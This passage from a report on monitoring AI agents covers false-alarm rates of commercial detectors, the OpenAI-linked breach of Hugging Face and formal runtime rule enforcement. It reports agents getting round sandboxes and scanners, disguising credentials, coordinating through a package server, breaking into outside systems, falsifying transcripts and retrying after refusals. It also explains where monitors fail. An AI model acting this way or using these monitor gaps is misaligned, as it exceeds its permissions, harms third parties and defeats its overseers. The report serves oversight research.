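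| Reviewers' verdict | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

The detector's precision was therefore 3.4%, or about one confirmed case for every 29 flagged sessions. Even if both candidates and all 26 unclear sessions were real cases, precision would be 8.0%.

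Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that looks like an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake found that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence in its verdict could replace knowing who had requested the work and whether they were authorised to request it. Blocking every flagged session would have stopped 561 pieces of authorised work to catch 21 real cases. A company can accept that ratio if people review the alarms afterwards, but not if the detector blocks sessions automatically. Snowflake reviewed the alarms before allowing the detector to block anything.

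The review can't show how many dangerous sessions the detector missed, because reviewers saw only the sessions it flagged. For illustration, suppose the detector had checked 100,000 sessions. If one in 10,000 unflagged sessions was dangerous, it missed about 10 and caught 68% of all dangerous sessions. If one in 1,000 was dangerous, it missed about 99 and caught 17%. The 610 reviewed sessions would be the same in both cases.

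Snowflake says that these results do not measure accuracy in production. It also mentions an accuracy of 98.2% for some faster models, but does not describe the test. Accuracy means little when real cases are rare. A program that called every session harmless would be right about 561 of the 582 sessions that the reviewers either confirmed or cleared, an accuracy of 96.4%.

The detector records lost inputs, empty answers and unreadable output as its own failures, not as harmless sessions. Otherwise, a detector that kept crashing would look the same as one that had found nothing.

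### What the detector is meant to catch

The detector in Snowflake's review looks for people who use an agent for cyberattacks or unauthorised access. Snowflake says it is not a general detector of agents that misbehave on their own. Some of the 21 confirmed cases did involve agents that did more than they were asked to, but these cases don't show what share of such behaviour the detector would catch.

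In another post, Snowflake describes a broader product called Dangerous Agent Activity Detection, which covers both harmful users and agents that overreach. It also covers biological threats and breaches of company policy. A model that is cheap to run screens every trajectory, and a stronger model then examines the suspicious ones with more context, such as the user's role and permissions.

The trials in that post provide little evidence about the wider coverage, because they involved only security testers and engineers. In about 6,000 sessions of authorised attack testing, the detector initially found risky activity by every participant, but raised no alerts once it took their permission into account. This is good evidence that context removes false alarms. However, a detector that automatically cleared all testers would also have raised no alerts, so a harder test would include a tester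 who went beyond what the company had authorised.

In about 12,000 trajectories from ordinary engineering work, the detector flagged three people. One was a real case, in which an agent had shut down a process for every user of a shared cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software development that resembled mapping a network. Three people are too few to estimate a rate, and one in three is not directly comparable with the much lower 21 in 610, which counts sessions rather than people.

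Snowflake looked for cases the detector had missed in these trials. Three language models independently read every trace, including those the detector had passed, and people reviewed the traces on which the models disagreed. This process would have missed any case that all three models wrongly passed. The post doesn't give the number of missed cases found.

The product now checks about 18,000 of Snowflake's own trajectories a day and flags under 0.2% of them, or fewer than 36. That is few enough to review, but the low rate could mean either that the detector raises few false alarms or that it misses a lot.

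### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google's detector also uses a check that takes little compute to decide what to examine more closely, but this check is statistical. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, Agent Anomaly Detection scans all of an agent's traffic for unusual sessions. A language model then reads those sessions and writes an explanation with a severity level and a recommended response. If a case needs more examination, a further stage looks at individual tool calls. In September 2026, Google offered the system only as a private preview.

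In Google's example, a user asks an agent to list a company's inventory 100 items at a time, and the agent repeatedly calls the same tool until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No single call is an error, but the first stage flags the unusual number of repeated calls, and the language model classifies the pattern as systematic copying. The system rates the finding critical, with a probability of 95%.

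That 95% is the system's score for one example, not a measured accuracy, and the article gives no detection or false-alarm rate. The example could itself be a false alarm, since the user may have been an employee preparing a stock count, who would need to retrieve the whole catalogue. Google says it is working on letting companies define their own anomalies, in ordinary language and in fixed rules, and test those definitions on past traffic. This would help with the problem Snowflake's reviewers found.

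A two-stage detector misses any dangerous session that its first stage doesn't select. If the first stage, a statistical check, selects 80% of dangerous sessions and the second, a language model, detects 90% of those, the system catches 72%. The loss may be largest for harm that looks statistically normal, such as one confidential file sent to the wrong address, because the language model might never receive the session.

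The detector runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it can't stop the action it flags. A company can write its application to fetch the findings and block later tool calls. That could stop an agent partway through copying a long catalogue, but it would be too late to stop a single email.

### OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents

OpenAI applies a language model to far more of its traffic. *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, published in March 2026, describes a system that covered 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from unusual or local set-ups. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning. The system sent more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

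IT Brief UK reported that in five months the system had monitored tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or roughly one for every few tens of thousands of trajectories. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system, so the figure is not a count of misbehaving agents.

The monitor caught agents disguising commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI thought the agents were too eager to finish their tasks and saw no sign that they had aims of their own. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. This is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have recognised such behaviour.

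OpenAI's evidence on missed cases is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This check is useful because the reports didn't come from the monitor. But employees tend to report what they notice, and subtle misbehaviour is probably harder for both people and monitors to see. The number of reports also matters. If there were ten and the monitor flagged them all, its true detection rate for such cases could still be as low as 74% (the lower 95% confidence limit).

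The monitor reviewed actions after agents had taken them. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that a faster version might eventually check actions beforehand. A review within 30 minutes can limit the damage from a long run, but many actions take only seconds.

### A persistent model and a monitor for whole runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes two incidents from the limited internal use of a new model that could work alone for very long periods. The model soon found ways around OpenAI's controls.

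In one case, OpenAI told the model to post the results of a public programming benchmark only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which asked people to submit results to a public GitHub page. Its sandbox (the isolated computer in which it ran) blocked the submission, so it spent an hour finding a weakness that would let it submit them. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked.

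In the other case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked a login credential, the model disguised the credential and said, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was doing so to get past the scanner. A monitor that read either text could have raised an alarm, but the scanner could not because it checked one action at a time.

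OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model continues. OpenAI had also found that its models tended to forget their instructions on long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that everything they missed was of low severity, but it gives no rates. The result is also hard to interpret because the model didn't always repeat the same action on replay, and because OpenAI had used these failures to develop the safeguards, so the test shows little about new kinds of misbehaviour.

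The "low severity" misses are also more serious than their label. In one, the model connected to other running machines without a good reason, and tried and failed to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out. Judging a miss by its outcome can make a monitor look safer than it is, because the same command might work next time.

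OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. It called the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative and said it was still reducing unnecessary interruptions. It did not publish a false-alarm rate.

### What was visible before the Hugging Face breach

On the day OpenAI published that post, its investigators found evidence that other agents had broken into Hugging Face. Those agents had been taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. The tests were meant to run in isolation, but the agents could reach a shared server that supplied software packages. They used it first as a message board and later to reach the internet.

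This timeline comes mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | Response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | Wrote a file to the package server for the first time | None reported |
| May 12 | Left a note there asking other agents for a missing file | None reported |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
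| June 27 | Scanned the internal network | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, and took the server offline |
| July 8 | Regained internet access and started a new message board, a day after the tests resumed | None reported |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intrusion and disclosed it on July 16 |
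| July 19 | Gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems | A security alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, and it connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI therefore had an alert two weeks before the breach, and the staff who answered it traced the activity to agents using the server as a message board. But the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Rebuilding the server erased the board, and agents created another within days.

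According to the Indian Express, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, thinks a monitor that checks each action can fail in four ways. The action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, or evade detection, or a human reviewer may wrongly clear it. Two of these failures happened in this case. OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not run on the ExploitGym tests, so the agents' actions never reached them. On June 27, people let a test continue after a correct alarm.

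The 99.9% coverage OpenAI reported in March applied only to internal coding work. A coverage figure should therefore come with a list of the places where agents run without a monitor. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol have access to tools.

### Detection at the time and detection in hindsight

Apart from the internal team's sighting in May, every detection during the incident came from ordinary security or system monitoring. OpenAI's tools detected network scanning, a failed server and unusual account activity. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's system used a language model to sort security alerts, and that a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face could see only the activity on its own machines, not the agents' instructions or reasoning. It still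 detected the intrusion within days, but by then the agents had spread through its systems over a weekend and taken credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

All the evidence for agent monitors is retrospective. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was "potentially outside intended scope". But OpenAI also says that, during its review, it used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour. The improved monitor should recognise the incident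 it was adjusted on, so the result is weak evidence that it would catch the next one. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless tests the monitor would have flagged.

OpenAI also ran its auto-review system on some of the recorded runs. This system uses another model to check tool calls that need special permission before the agent makes them. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

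Even a correct alert a day earlier might not have stopped the breach, since the alert on June 27 did not stop the test. OpenAI's new response rule may therefore matter as much as its wider monitoring. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

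How much this rule disrupts work depends on what share of the serious alerts are real. If that share were as low as it was for Snowflake's alerts, staff would have to clear about 28 false alarms for each real one, and each false alarm they couldn't clear in time would halt some legitimate research.

### Signals that appear only across agents

Coordination between agents that are supposed to work alone is a strong warning sign. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 such agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. Over 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face came from this group.

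The agents also divided the work. One of them sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed its assignments on. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators chose at random had received work that originated with it. A monitor that read each run separately could detect a suspicious request to one agent, but not that hundreds of requests came from the same source.

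Combining runs can also make a weak signal much clearer. Suppose 1% of ordinary runs try to reach a forbidden address, and this rises to 3% when agents are sharing ideas. A single attempt is only weak evidence that agents are sharing ideas. But across 1,200 independent runs, the expected number of attempts rises from 12 to 36. Since chance alone would typically move the count by only three or four, 36 would be an obvious anomaly. Real runs aren't fully independent, however. A broken tool could lead hundreds of agents to try the same workaround at once, causing a false alarm about coordination, though the fault would probably still be worth investigating.

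A simpler monitor could have used a fixed rule instead of a learned baseline. The agents needed the package server only to download software, so a rule that flagged any file or message they wrote there could have raised an alarm on April 20, 82 days before the attack on Hugging Face. This is also hindsight, since someone would have had to think of the rule in advance. OpenAI doesn't say how often agents write to the server for harmless reasons. Many runs also shared one login, which would have made it harder to tell from the server's log which agent had written what.

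A monitor for slow change might have needed to track serious unauthorised messages separately. OpenAI later examined a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack and found that the overall rate of unauthorised messages had stayed fairly constant. Only the more serious kind, such as agents sharing data with each other, had risen sharply.

Task difficulty was another signal, which OpenAI could have measured beforehand. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. A company could watch long runs on unsolved tasks more closely, or give agents a clear way to report that a task is impossible.

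The published records show that many agents openly described what they were doing as outside their task, and some refused to join. One wrote that it was looking at "clearly infrastructure hacking". Chetan Arora's view that none of the agents looked suspicious individually therefore seems too strong. A monitor could treat a refusal as a report about the other agents, and a single refusal might be enough to prompt a check of the whole group.

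### Records that the agents could alter

Traces also need careful handling because agents can falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were falsified in places, because agents had found a way to make one command appear in the record while another ran. All the falsification they saw was small in scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different record from the investigators' transcripts, but neither report explains the apparent conflict.

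Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents' access to OpenAI's systems also let them read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of a security monitoring tool. The report doesn't say that they used these to interfere with the tool, but their access is a good reason to keep a monitor's credentials where agents can't reach them even if they take over the surrounding system.

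The independent investigation has limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, so many that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They looked mostly at July 7 to July 13, and OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their scope, so the account of the missed warnings in May and June comes largely from OpenAI.

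### Medicare and the retry after a refusal

Much less is public about the Medicare incident, in which an OpenAI agent tried another route after being refused. The Indian Express doesn't give the dates of the access or its discovery, so it's unclear from its account how long the access went unnoticed. It also doesn't say whether a monitor was running.

The warning sign Arora drew from this case, a new attempt after a refusal, also appeared in several of the others. The persistent model looked for a way out when its sandbox blocked external access, and disguised a credential when a scanner blocked it. On July 9, one of the ExploitGym agents tried to reach the internet, was refused, and then found a way around the network controls.

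These examples may make the signal look more reliable than it is, because they all come from runs that went wrong. Agents also meet refusals during ordinary work, such as when a password has expired or a website is busy, and retrying is often the right response. Permission checks and troubleshooting were among the main causes of false alarms at Snowflake. None of these companies has published how often harmless runs contain a retry after a refusal, so nobody can yet calculate the precision of an alarm based on such retries.

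The signal would probably work better if it covered only agents that receive a clear refusal and then try to reach the same information with a different login, tool or address. Repeating the same request after a timeout is usually harmless, and asking the user for permission is what the agent should do. To recognise attempts to get around a refusal, the monitor needs a record of why the earlier request failed and what the agent was trying to reach. Many logs contain only an error code, which may not distinguish a refusal from a fault.

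OpenAI could test this rule on its existing data. It is searching its old records for unauthorised access and, according to The Indian Express, has told more than 100 organisations that its agents may have been involved in such activity. Running the rule on those incidents and on a random sample of harmless runs would give a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, though the detection rate would cover only the incidents that OpenAI's search had found.

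### Incidents that companies didn't disclose

Public reports also leave out incidents that companies keep to themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, in events much like those before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the agents' activity for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees.

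If the employees' account is right, people at OpenAI knew about a second case of unauthorised coordination while outsiders could study only one. Counts of public incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often agents misbehave or how often monitors catch them. A company with a good monitor and a policy of openness could easily appear to have more incidents than a company with neither.

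## Enforcing written rules and what that guarantees

Every monitor described so far can miss a violation. A program that checks each proposed action against a precise rule, and blocks the action if the rule forbids it, can guarantee that a particular event never happens. The guarantee covers rare and unfamiliar runs as well as common ones, and the program needs no training data. But only some requirements can be enforced this way, and the conditions the guarantee depends on are easy to break in practice.

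### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider showed that if a monitor can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one, every requirement it can enforce is a safety property. A safety property is a requirement whose violation can always be recognised after a finite number of steps.

This follows from the information the monitor has. It observes only one run, so each run must meet or break the requirement by itself. It cannot observe later steps, so it must reject a prefix that breaks the requirement even if the agent was about to correct the problem. It must also act at a definite step, so every run that breaks the requirement must do so within finitely many steps.

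A company might want its customer-feedback agent to meet any of these requirements:

| Requirement | Enforceable by stopping the run? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No email to an outside address after reading a confidential file | Yes | The forbidden email is a definite step |
| The employee eventually receives the summary | No | However long the run has lasted, the summary could still arrive |
| The employee receives the summary within ten minutes | No | Stopping the agent does not stop the clock |
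| The email reveals nothing about the customers' data | No | The answer depends on what the agent would have written if the data had been different |

Some safety properties, such as the ten-minute limit, cannot be enforced in this way. The monitor could enforce a limit of ten steps by stopping the agent after the tenth, although the employee would still have no summary.

A company can add rules one at a time, because monitors running side by side enforce all their rules. A monitor can also enforce a stricter rule than the company wants. In the extreme case, it never lets the agent start, which breaks no safety property but prevents the agent from doing any work.

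### A two-state automaton for customer data

An automaton is a set of states with instructions for moving between them. In one of Schneider's examples, a two-state automaton enforces the rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The same design works for the rule that the customer-feedback agent must not email an outside address after reading a confidential file.

| Current state | Proposed action | Decision | Next state |
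|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Read a confidential file | Allow | Exposed |
| Clean | Anything else | Allow | Clean |
| Exposed | Email an outside address | Block | Exposed |
| Exposed | Anything else | Allow | Exposed |

In the three-step run from the start of this report, the agent begins in the clean state. Reading the customer file moves it to the exposed state. The automaton then allows the agent to write the summary but blocks its attempt to email the summary outside the company. Schneider's version would stop the whole run instead of just blocking the email.

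The clean and exposed states are the same as in the earlier Markov chain. Unlike the chain, the automaton does not estimate risk, and it lets the agent keep working until the agent tries to send the email.

The wording of the rule affects which of the ten runs in the earlier table are blocked. If the customer files all carry the right label, the automaton blocks the leaks in runs 2 and 7, including the Friday email that the statistical monitor missed. It also blocks run 9, where the agent had permission to email the company's law firm. It misses runs 5 and 10 because copying records to a public folder and uploading a file to a translation site are not emails. A broader rule against making data available outside the company would stop all four leaks, but it would still block run 9 unless someone wrote an exception for the law firm.

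### Conditions for the guarantee

The automaton guarantees that the agent never sends an outside email after a confidential read. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) proves a general version of this result by induction. The agent has broken no rule before its first action. After that, the monitor releases each action only if the run will still comply once the action is added, so the run complies at every step.

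The proof holds only if every action passes through the check. An agent that can run scripts may be able to send an email from inside a script, and the harness would record only that the agent ran a script. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some hidden deep in the system, and that the rule has to cover them all. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached the internet through a server meant only for software packages, a route that a rule about email or web browsing would have missed.

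The monitor must also check actions one at a time. Some harnesses let a model propose several tool calls at once. If the monitor checked a file read and an outside email together, it would allow both, because the agent would not yet have read the file. The agent could not yet quote the file in its email, but it could attach the file.

If the monitor crashes or takes too long to answer, the harness must hold the action back. If it lets the action through, the guarantee fails whenever the monitor does, though many companies might prefer this so that work can continue. The monitor's state must also be stored where the agent cannot change it.

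The rule works only if the labels are right. If the agent read an unlabelled copy of the customer file, the run would stay in the clean state. The same would happen if it read a note in its memory containing customer details from last week, because the automaton starts each run in the clean state. A company could store the exposed state with the memory, but an agent that had once read a confidential file might then never be allowed to email an outside address again.

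Finally, the rule has to match what the company meant. If it defines "outside address" as any address that does not end in the company's domain, it will allow an email to an internal mailing list with outside members. The monitor can't detect this mistake, so someone has to test the rule on realistic cases. Ferrando's earlier vision paper suggests that language models could help turn plain-language requirements into formal rules, but warns that subtle flaws in the rules they draft could undermine the guarantee.

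### Why the rule blocks a cleaned summary

Suppose the agent reads the confidential file, counts how many customers complained about each product, and tries to email only the totals to an outside design firm. The email contains no personal details, but the automaton blocks it. The automaton has recorded the same read and attempted send as in the leak, so it cannot distinguish the two runs.

The company's actual goal is to control what information the email reveals. Schneider points out that this kind of monitor can prevent unwanted information flow only by enforcing a stricter rule, which may also block harmless runs.

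The company could add a program that checks the text of each summary before approving it. The automaton would then allow an exposed agent to send exactly the approved text. This would let the totals through, but the automaton would guarantee only that no email leaves after a confidential read unless the checker has approved it. If the checker were a language model that missed personal details in 2% of the summaries containing them, the automaton would apply its rule correctly and still let that 2% out.

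### Changing actions instead of stopping the run

A monitor that can suppress or insert actions as well as stop a run can enforce more requirements than one that can only stop it. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied such monitors and required that the resulting actions obey the rule (soundness) and that runs that already obeyed it keep their meaning (transparency).

Suppose a company requires an entry in its accounts for every refund, and the agent may make the entry before or after the refund. This requirement is not a safety property, because a later entry repairs a refund made without one. A monitor that can only stop the run has no good option when the refund comes first. If it allows the refund, the agent might never make the entry, but if it stops the run, it might interrupt an agent that was about to make one. An edit automaton can hold the refund back until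 the agent makes the entry, then release both.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that an edit automaton can enforce any property of individual finite runs by holding back every action until the run so far obeys the property, then releasing them all.

However, this proof assumes that delaying an action does not change its meaning. An AI agent usually needs the result of one action before it can choose the next. A monitor could hold an email in an outbox and tell the agent that it was queued, but if it held back a file read, the agent would have nothing to summarise. Ligatti and colleagues showed that even edit automata can enforce only safety properties when the agent may attempt actions in any order and the monitor must pass on each action of a compliant run before the agent chooses the next.

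The company could often avoid the problem by choosing a stricter rule. If the agent had to make the accounts entry before issuing the refund, an ordinary stopping monitor could enforce the order. The monitor would also block some agents that would have made the entry afterwards.

Letting a run continue after a block creates another difficulty. Ferrando distinguishes an attempted action from its effect. If the monitor counts a blocked email as a completed violation, it may reject everything the agent does afterwards. Resetting the monitor would be worse, because it would erase the record that the agent has read a confidential file. The monitor should keep that record, log the blocked email only as an attempt, and check the next action against the actions that took effect.

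### Rule languages for agents

*AgentSpec* (2025) describes a language for writing rules of this kind for AI agents. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule could be triggered when the agent is about to make a payment, check whether the amount is above a limit, and if so require the user to confirm it. The researchers built versions for self-driving cars, agents that run code and agents that act in physical environments.

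What a rule guarantees depends on the response it triggers. If the user must confirm every large payment, none can go through unconfirmed. *AgentSpec* also offers a response in which the agent examines its own behaviour. This may prevent mistakes, but it can't guarantee that the payment won't go through, because the outcome depends on the agent's judgement.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that rules for agents typically inspect the pending action and at most a flag set by an earlier step, though they note that *AgentSpec* supports some rules about history. A flag is enough for the two-state automaton, but some rules need more detail, such as which customer approved which payment.

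Agent-C, another system, uses temporal constraints, which are rules about the order of actions. According to Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, people write its rules by hand in linear temporal logic (LTL). This logic adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. With G for "always from now on", the customer-data rule is

G(read confidential file → G ¬email outside address).

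In words, once the agent reads a confidential file, it must never email an outside address. A program can turn this formula into the two-state automaton.

### Five rules replayed on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested how well general rules about history work on existing records of agents. They used metric first-order temporal logic, which can also refer to particular people, files or payments and to the time between events. They wrote five rules, each of which requires approval before a risky kind of action:

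| Kind of action | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroying something | Deleting a file, cancelling a booking |
| Removing a protection | Disabling a control, unlocking something |
| Committing money | Transferring money, paying a bill |
| Sending something outside | Sending an email, sharing a file |
| Operating or configuring something | Adjusting a device, changing a setting |

A program sorted each tool into these groups using keywords in its name. An existing monitor called MonPoly then checked recorded runs against the rules, without rerunning any agent. The main test used GPT-4o's runs on AgentDojo. The evaluation also used STAC, a set of attacks built from tool calls that mostly look harmless individually, and R-Judge, a set of safe and unsafe agent records.

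| Benchmark | Harmful runs the rules flagged | Harmless runs the rules flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (successful attacks) | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | No harmless runs in the benchmark |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

Three other monitors found the same 347 STAC chains as MonPoly, and one of them has a machine-checked proof that its algorithm is correct. This is very good evidence that MonPoly applied the rules correctly, but it doesn't show that the rules were good. The rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, so they would be unsuitable for automatic blocking, and the researchers recommend using them only to select runs for human review.

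The rules have poor precision because AgentDojo contains no approvals, so a rule that forbids payments without approval flags every payment. A list of risky keywords would do equally well. On the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because those tasks normally involve paying people. On the travel tasks, which involve few payments or messages, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

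In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, with a median lead of one tool call. In another 17.7%, it came on the harmful call itself. An automatic block could stop the harmful call in either case, but a person would rarely have time to react. Some of the early alarms probably had nothing to do with the attack, since the agent was also working on the user's task. The rules also flagged about 20% of runs in which the attack failed, judging from the published counts.

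Every chain in STAC is an attack, but only 11.8% produced an alarm before the final step. In one chain, the agent searched a database, read a record, called a tool named confirm_for_deletion and then deleted something. The monitor counted the third call as approval and raised no alarm. An agent should not be able to satisfy a rule requiring approval by calling a tool itself. Ferrando makes the same point about a model's claim that it has approval.

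The rules did worst on R-Judge because many of its unsafe records involve harmful content, such as misinformation, bad advice or private details in a message. The order of tool calls reveals little about such harms. About 29% of the STAC cases have the same problem.

### A mislabelled tool

The study also shows how a wrong label can disable a correct rule. Kekatos and colleagues originally treated any tool with "ack" in its name as a sign of approval, because they were looking for acknowledgements. "Slack" contains the same letters, so adding someone to Slack or removing them counted as approval for everything the agent did afterwards. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

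The final keywords gave the right main group for 47 of 54 tools that the researchers had labelled by hand. Using the hand-made labels for those tools would have raised detection on AgentDojo from 70.1% to 79.9%, but also the share of harmless runs flagged from 29.3% to 43.9%. Better labels made the rules apply to more risky actions, including legitimate ones.

### Tying a payment to a known payee

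A more specific rule can separate some legitimate payments from attacks. Suppose an agent reads an inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one run, it pays a supplier whose account appears in the transaction history. In another, it pays an account that appears only in a malicious email. The agent calls the same tools in both runs, so a monitor needs to check whether the account appears in the transaction history to tell them apart.

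Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general payment rule with one that flags a payment only if the payee has not appeared in earlier account data. They changed the rule about outgoing emails in a similar way, using the addresses in the user's contacts and calendar.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
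| Any outgoing message or file without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee rule is a clear improvement, although the reduction from eleven false alarms to six comes from only 25 harmless banking runs. Across all the models in AgentDojo, the new rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless banking runs and added none. The researchers report this as highly significant, but the new rule can only flag runs that the old one also flagged, so it could not have added any false alarms. The size of the reduction is therefore more informative than the significance test.

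The benefit also shrinks when the specific rules run alongside the other general rules. On banking and office tasks combined, the share of harmless runs that raised any alarm fell from 40.8% to 32.4%, and the detection rate fell from 80.6% to 79.6%. Many harmless runs still broke one of the other rules.

A rule like this depends on a trustworthy history, and an attacker may be able to falsify that history so that a stranger looks like a known payee. Accepting a payee only when it came from a lookup the agent had actually made prevented the kind of falsification the researchers tested.

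### What the records leave out

Kekatos and colleagues checked how often the three benchmarks contain the information that rules about history need.

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Actual times | None | None | None |
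| State of the system | None | None | None |
| Whether an action can be undone | None | None | None |

Adding an approval field to AgentDojo would not help by itself. Each of its runs has a single user message, which comes before the agent has proposed anything, so the user never gets to approve an action. STAC has more conversation, but only 3 of its 483 chains include an approval before the harmful step.

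Approvals are common when a benchmark allows them. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose rules require the agent to ask before changing anything, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain an approval before the change. But τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch. Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining τ-bench's style of conversation with AgentDojo's attacks.

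They also propose that every record of an agent's action should have twelve fields. For the email in the customer-feedback example, these might contain:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| timestamp | The time of the email |
| actor | The customer-feedback agent |
| tool | The email tool |
| action | Send |
| object | The summary |
| recipient | The outside address |
| source | The confidential customer file |
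| approval_id | Empty, because nobody approved the email |
| session_id | The number of the run |
| state_before | Draft |
| state_after | Sent |
| trust_domain | Internal company data |

Existing benchmarks record the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and the recipient. The researchers say the other fields would be easy to add because the harness has all twelve fields when the agent calls a tool. This seems optimistic for the source field, since a harness often can't tell which documents influenced a summary.

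Because the benchmarks don't include times, Kekatos and colleagues had to test rules with deadlines on logs they wrote themselves. In one log, the monitor allowed the agent to export data 12 hours after the user consented, but flagged the same action 48 hours after consent. This confirms that the logic can express a 24-hour limit, but doesn't show how often such a rule would prevent harm.

All the results come from replaying old runs, so they don't show how an agent would behave after a block. The researchers point to Maris, which calls MonPoly while agents are running, but its tests covered only three specially built applications with 20 invented queries each. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second and used no more than 14 megabytes of memory.

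### How many attacks a set of rules can cover

A monitor can enforce every one of its rules perfectly and still miss most attacks, if the attacks don't break those rules. Zhang tries to calculate a limit on how many attacks a fixed set of rules can catch. The argument treats each rule as matching one attack pattern, such as checking a balance and then making a transfer a few steps later. With n rules, the share of attacks the monitor catches can be no higher than the combined share of the n most common patterns:

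detection rate ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

If attackers use ten patterns equally often, four rules can catch at most 40% of attacks. If one pattern accounts for 90% of attacks, a single rule could catch 90%.

To test this, Zhang derived eight rules from 847 attack runs on GPT-4o mini, using AgentDojo's banking and office tasks. Two of the rules flagged more than 5% of harmless runs, so Zhang switched them off. The monitor then faced attacks on eight models, including these five:

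| Model under attack | Calculated ceiling | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 98% | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 50% |
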